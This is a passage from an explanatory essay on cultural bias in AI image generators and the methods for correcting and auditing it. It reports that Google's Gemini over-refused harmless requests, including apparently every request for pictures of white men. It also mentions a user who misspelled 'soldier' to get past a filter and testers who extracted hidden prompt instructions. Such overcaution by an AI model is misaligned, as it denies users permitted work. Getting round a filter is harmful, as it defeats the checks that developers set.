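Suppose the national government denies that the minority in the historic town is a distinct people, and asks a developer to leave out the minority's district and the language on its shop signs. The government can then no longer claim to speak for everyone. The UN Declaration and the Faro Convention offer little practical protection here, because both rely mainly on states to act, and this state wants the minority hidden. A version of a chatbot adapted to national law could leave the minority out without users noticing.

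OpenAI was evidently aware of the general danger when it announced its country partnerships. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) notes that the announcement referred to preventing governments from using AI to "amass control", and that people disagree widely about what democratic AI means. A developer could make a commitment like OpenAI's more specific by separating corrections from removals. Anyone can check a ministry's report that a road sign has the wrong colour, but if the ministry asks for a district to be removed from images, the developer should publish the request. It should also tell users when a law has changed their pictures.

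Asking residents may not be safe in such a country, so their silence doesn't show that they approve. Members of the minority who live abroad can speak more freely.

Some groups have good reasons for not wanting their places shown. Article 12 of the UN Declaration includes a right to privacy at religious and cultural sites. Carroll and colleagues describe a Smithsonian policy which recognises that some material may be private to particular clans, or may threaten a community's wellbeing if outsiders see it. A developer asked to stop generating images of a shrine would therefore have to find out whether the request came from the people who worship there or from a government ministry that wants those people forgotten.

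## Changing the default and checking the result

A developer can change a default by adding training pictures, adjusting the image model, editing the instructions for revising prompts, or changing what the interface shows and asks the user. Editing the instructions is much cheaper than new training, but it can't supply knowledge that the image model lacks.

### Training on local pictures

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small collection of examples. In *SCoFT* (2024), an early test of this, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues recruited at least five people for each of five countries (China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria), all with long experience of living there. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned pictures that they had taken themselves or found online. This gave 150 to 200 pictures per country, covering both traditional and modern life.

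With so few examples, a model may simply learn to copy them. To prevent this, the researchers had a program write plainer captions for the same pictures, and penalised the model if it treated the detailed caption very differently from the plain ones. They also used the model's own mistakes. For each local picture *x⁺*, the original model made a counterpart *x⁻* with the same layout. If *d* is the visual distance between two pictures, the penalty for a new picture *x* is

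$$\max\big(d(x,x^{+})-\lambda\,d(x,x^{-})+m,\;0\big),$$

where *λ* sets how much the counterpart counts and *m* is a safety margin. Training therefore pulls new pictures towards the local one and away from what the model would have drawn before.

Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked pictures from the original model and three fine-tuned versions, with 1 as best and 4 as worst. The full method improved the average rank for stereotyping from 2.98 to 1.91 and for offensiveness from 3.07 to 1.78. Ranks only compare the versions with each other, so pictures from the best-ranked version could still be stereotyped or offensive. The automatic measure CLIPScore fell slightly, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected the improvement.

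Newer work adds a way to control the strength of the change. Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, separately for each of 16 countries. They subtracted the original model's internal numbers *θ*₀ from the fine-tuned ones to get a "cultural vector" *τ*, then added back only part of it:

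$$\theta=\theta_0+\alpha\,\tau.$$

At *α* = 0 the model is unchanged, and at *α* = 1 it is fully fine-tuned. The researchers mostly used 0.7. GPT-4o scored the pictures from 1 to 5 for cultural fit, exaggeration and invented content. The table shows the first two scores for models trained on 100 generated pictures per country.

| Pictures tested | Model | Cultural fit (higher is better) | Exaggeration (lower is better) |
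|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of activities | Original | 3.44 | 2.28 |
| | Fully fine-tuned | 4.49 | 2.39 |
| | 70% strength | 4.56 | 2.00 |
| Activities held out of training | Original | 3.42 | 2.35 |
| | Fully fine-tuned | 3.62 | 2.78 |
| | 70% strength | 3.70 | 2.44 |

The held-out activities are the better guide to ordinary use. On those, most of the gain in cultural fit disappeared, and exaggeration rose slightly instead of falling. Full fine-tuning made exaggeration clearly worse. A developer who tested only familiar activities would have missed these problems.

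The training pictures in that table came from other companies' generators. Training on real photographs led to slightly less exaggeration on the full set but a poorer cultural fit, and people from the countries preferred the results of training on generated pictures in 62.1% of comparisons. Malakouti and colleagues suggest that automatic searches for real photographs may return irrelevant ones. That is a reason to pay residents for better photographs, since a model trained on other generators' pictures can also reproduce their clichés.

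Corrections for different countries also interfere with one another. When the researchers averaged the vectors of several countries, the pictures became less faithful to each of them. For a country with no pictures of its own, combining the other 15 countries' vectors equally gave worse results than leaving the model unchanged. Giving more weight to culturally similar countries, as judged from written descriptions, gave slightly better results than the original model. A developer therefore can't correct 200 countries one at a time and assume that the corrections will still work when combined.

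### Using what the model already knows

Some models seem able to produce more culturally specific images than they do by default. *Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two multilingual generators with requests such as "a traditional building" in Portuguese. The pictures often looked culturally neutral or English-influenced, but naming a culture in the request, for example by adding "Italian", brought out much clearer local features.

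The researchers then looked for the units in one model that responded to such phrases. When they switched off a small set of these units, the share of pictures that AI judges matched to the right culture fell from 35.6% to 7.7%, compared with a fall to 33.0% when they switched off the same number at random. A developer could amplify the units that respond to the phrases, or train a small addition to the layer that contains them, without retraining the whole model.

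This definition of success can favour stereotypes. The judges had to choose one of 15 languages or regions from the picture alone, which is easier when it shows a recognisable costume than when it shows an ordinary side street. Shi and colleagues asked their annotators to reject cues that didn't match real life, but a developer who used this score alone could still make a default more stereotyped while appearing to improve it.

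### Editing the revision instructions

Prompt revision is easier to change because its instructions are ordinary text. A developer could tell the language model not to add weather, landmarks or costume unless the request calls for them. The model could also add facts to the request. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) describes a system that looks up an unfamiliar cultural object on Wikipedia and other websites, adds its context and visual details to the request, then scores and rewrites the expanded request until it scores high enough.

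Adding facts to a prompt helps only if the image model can draw what they describe. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), a study of prompt rewriting, acknowledges that a better prompt can't supply knowledge of an extremely rare object the image model has never learned. This would explain why a generator drew the wrong dumpling when told that banku was a dumpling.

Automatic revision can also spoil a request that was already precise. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. In the study, automatic revision removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. This suggests that image generators should revise "a street in Lagos" more freely than a detailed description of one particular street.

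The same article gives an example of a simple rule that can fit a place badly. In December 2023, Derek Leben extracted text from GPT-4 that told it to assign people different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". If the list had five ancestries, four people in a picture would share one ancestry less than 1% of the time (5 × 0.2⁴), whether the picture showed an airport in London or a farming village in Nigeria. The instruction was gone by January 2024. In March 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its image generator's demographic choices might not match particular cultural or geographic populations.

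### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot is the best-known case of a correction gone wrong. Early in February 2024, Google gave it a feature that made pictures of people with the image model Imagen 2. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asked for, say, football players or a person walking a dog might not want to see only one ethnicity.

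Google seems to have done this at least partly by editing users' requests. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that the AI expert Peter Gostev got Gemini to reveal its revised prompts and found that they mentioned different ethnicities. OpenAI had announced a similar approach for DALL-E 2 in July 2022, for prompts that described a person, such as "firefighter", without specifying race or gender.

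The rule failed when the request already implied who should appear. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities, requests for America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope and German soldiers of 1943 returned almost exclusively people of colour. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes images of Black, Asian and Indigenous soldiers in Nazi uniforms, which a user got by misspelling "soldier" to get past a filter. Gemini also seemed to refuse every request for pictures of white men, according to the newsletter Stratechery, cited in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*.

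Google paused generating any pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, Raghavan blamed two faults. The tuning had not allowed for cases that "should clearly not show a range", and the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, so it refused harmless requests. He wrote that users who ask for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, should get an accurate picture.

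A comparison with another Google tool supports the view that the main fault lay outside the image model. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* reports that ImageFX, which used the same image model, Imagen 2, without Gemini, drew historical scenes correctly. This was a journalist's trial rather than a controlled test, and ImageFX may have had its own rules. But if the model could already draw these scenes correctly, retraining it would have been the wrong fix.

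The pause lasted six months. On 28 August 2024, Google announced that pictures of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3. Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again* reports that paying, English-speaking users would get them first, and that Google would not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. Thurrott's *Google Brings Custom Chatbots and Better Image Generation Capabilities to Gemini* quotes Dave Citron, a Google product manager, claiming "significant progress". The limits on identifiable people and children address a different risk from the historical errors, and "significant progress" is too vague for outsiders to check.

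A correction for places could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer added modern flats and offices to pictures of Lagos because they showed too much poverty. That might improve pictures of "a street in Lagos" but make those of "a street in Lagos in 1890" and "a canal in Makoko" inaccurate. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced a test for such errors. It includes the racial or gender make-up of 756 groups who took part in real historical events, so a developer can measure how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy.

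### Giving the user more to work with

An image generator can avoid relying on one guess by offering several varied pictures. Four pictures drawn at random often show the same kind of scene, so the system should first choose different scenes, such as a residential street, a market and a waterfront, and then write a prompt for each. Its instructions must also specify what may vary. If the request names a town and a date, every picture must keep both, though the kind of street can change.

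Variety in one respect doesn't guarantee it in others. AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* tested Adobe Firefly in 2023 and found that it apparently rewrote requests to vary people's skin tone and gender. Firefly also adapted images to the user's country, so "a presidential candidate" appeared with Spanish or German flags. But the scenes still looked like American election rallies, and neither country's citizens elect a president.

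A system can also ask the user a question. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built three versions of such a system at Google DeepMind. One of them chose its question by multiplying a detail's importance by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$\text{score}=\text{importance}\times\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the system gives to each option. Suppose that for "a street in Pisa" it gives 60%, 30% and 10% to three kinds of street, with an importance of 0.9. The score is 0.81. Five equally likely wall colours with an importance of 0.2 score 0.32, so the system asks about the kind of street. But if it is 98% sure that the street has a view of the tower, the score for that detail is only 0.09, and it asks about the paint. The stronger the default, the less likely this method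 is to question it.

The researchers tested the systems on simulated users who each had a particular target picture in mind. After 15 questions, the best system raised a score for matching the target from 0.30 to 0.78 on one set of pictures. People also ranked four pictures at a time, three of which came from systems that asked questions. One of those three came first in about 80% or more of cases, compared with the 75% expected by chance. In the rankings for content, the generator that asked nothing came first in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the set of pictures.

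Many people who ask for "a street in Pisa" have no particular picture in mind and may not know what the choices are. Multiple-choice answers help, but Hahn and colleagues suggest offering the options the system considers most probable, so its defaults would still shape the list. People also found faults in up to 14% of the questions, such as excessive length. In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 60% thought questions were likely or very likely to help them, and another 31% thought they could. But these users were judging a proposal and might feel differently about answering questions every day.

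Showing the revised prompt interrupts people less. A user who sees "snow-dusted buildings" in the prompt for a Finnish office can delete the snow before the picture appears. OpenAI's programming interface already returns this text, so the company could show it to everyone. But seeing the text helps only users who notice the problem, and someone who has never been to Finland may assume the snow belongs there. Users also can't use it to catch details the image model adds by itself, such as a kind of street the text never mentions.

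### A before-and-after check

Suppose a developer edits its revision instructions to reduce stereotypes of a country. An auditor sends 100 everyday requests, such as one for a person waiting for a bus in that country, before the change and again afterwards. The auditor also sends 100 requests for a named festival where people do wear traditional dress. These numbers are invented.

| Test | Before | After |
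|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped pictures in 100 everyday requests | 45 | 20 |
| Correct traditional dress in 100 festival requests | 95 | 70 |

A press release could truthfully announce that stereotypes had fallen by more than half. But incorrect festival pictures have risen from 5 to 30, six times as many. Both changes are too large to be chance. If the two sets of pictures are independent, the 95% margin for the difference between two shares is

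$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}},$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares before and after, and *n* is 100. Everyday stereotypes therefore fell by about 12 to 38 percentage points, and correct festival dress fell by about 15 to 35.

The auditor has to test both everyday and festival requests because a crude rule and a good one can give the same result on the everyday ones. A rule that removes traditional dress from every picture will reduce stereotypes at bus stops, but only the festival requests show whether the system still includes the dress where it belongs. Testing festivals alone would be just as misleading, since the original system scored 95 on them while stereotyping almost half of its everyday pictures.

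Combining the two tests into one score would hide the damage. If 9,500 of every 10,000 requests are everyday ones and 500 are for the festival, total faults fall from 4,300 to 2,050. The 125 extra festival faults barely affect that total, though they all reach people who asked for something specific. The developer should set a minimum score for each test before making the change. In this case, the developer would probably have to rewrite the rule so that it doesn't apply to requests that name a festival, then run both tests again.

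Residents should judge the festival clothes. Kiden and colleagues found that unsuitable clothing was a recurring complaint in all eight of their country groups. The auditor should mix the old and new pictures so that the judges can't tell which is which. The auditor should also include pictures made from requests that the developer didn't use while making the change.

An evaluation should count refusals separately, because a system that refused every festival request would produce no incorrect dress. When Urman and colleagues tested DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5, the models blocked some requests, disproportionately political ones about non-Western or authoritarian countries. The evaluation should also check other countries, since vectors for different countries can interfere with each other.

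### How far correction can go

Kerche and colleagues, who ran the forced-choice audit of ChatGPT, argue that bias is part of generative AI itself, "not a correctable anomaly". They attribute it to centuries in which rich countries produced most of the world's maps, books and statistics, and to the people who design and own the systems. They still recommend repairs, including giving more weight to community sources, paying to digitise local archives, and publishing results by region. But they expect these to "at best reduce harm", because archives will remain sparse in some places and the market will keep rewarding generic answers. They also warn that companies may learn to score well on an audit without changing much else.

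The prompt-revision experiment points to a more manageable change, since part of the stereotyping enters through a step that a developer can edit. Urman and colleagues call removing stereotyped words from revised prompts necessary but not sufficient, and leave open whether it would work without changes to the image model.

The two positions overlap, but they imply different results after a developer edits the revision step. Neither team lists these predictions, but they follow from the teams' arguments.

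| Test after the edit | If the bias is mainly structural | If much of it enters at revision |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "chalet" and "snow" | They become rarer, but other clichés replace them | They become rarer, and the pictures become more varied |
| Places with few records | They gain much less than well-documented places | They gain wherever revision had added the cliché |
| Topics outside the audit | They improve little | They improve about as much as the tested topics |
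| A new image model | The old pattern returns | The gain mostly lasts if the edited instructions remain |

In the prompt-revision experiment, restoring the original requests reduced flattening far more for Britain than for India, where the image models produced many stereotypes even without the revisions. The same edit would therefore probably help some countries far more than others.

Fine-tuning a generator on a few hundred pictures from residents changed how people ranked its output, which complicates the structural argument. Kerche and colleagues could reply that somebody has to make and pay for those pictures, and that some communities may not want AI companies to use them. Their audit tested a language model's rankings of places, not its pictures, and they didn't try any of the repairs they discuss. To test their claim, a developer would have to edit the revision step, add local pictures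 and measure how much bias remained for places such as Cameroon as well as Switzerland.
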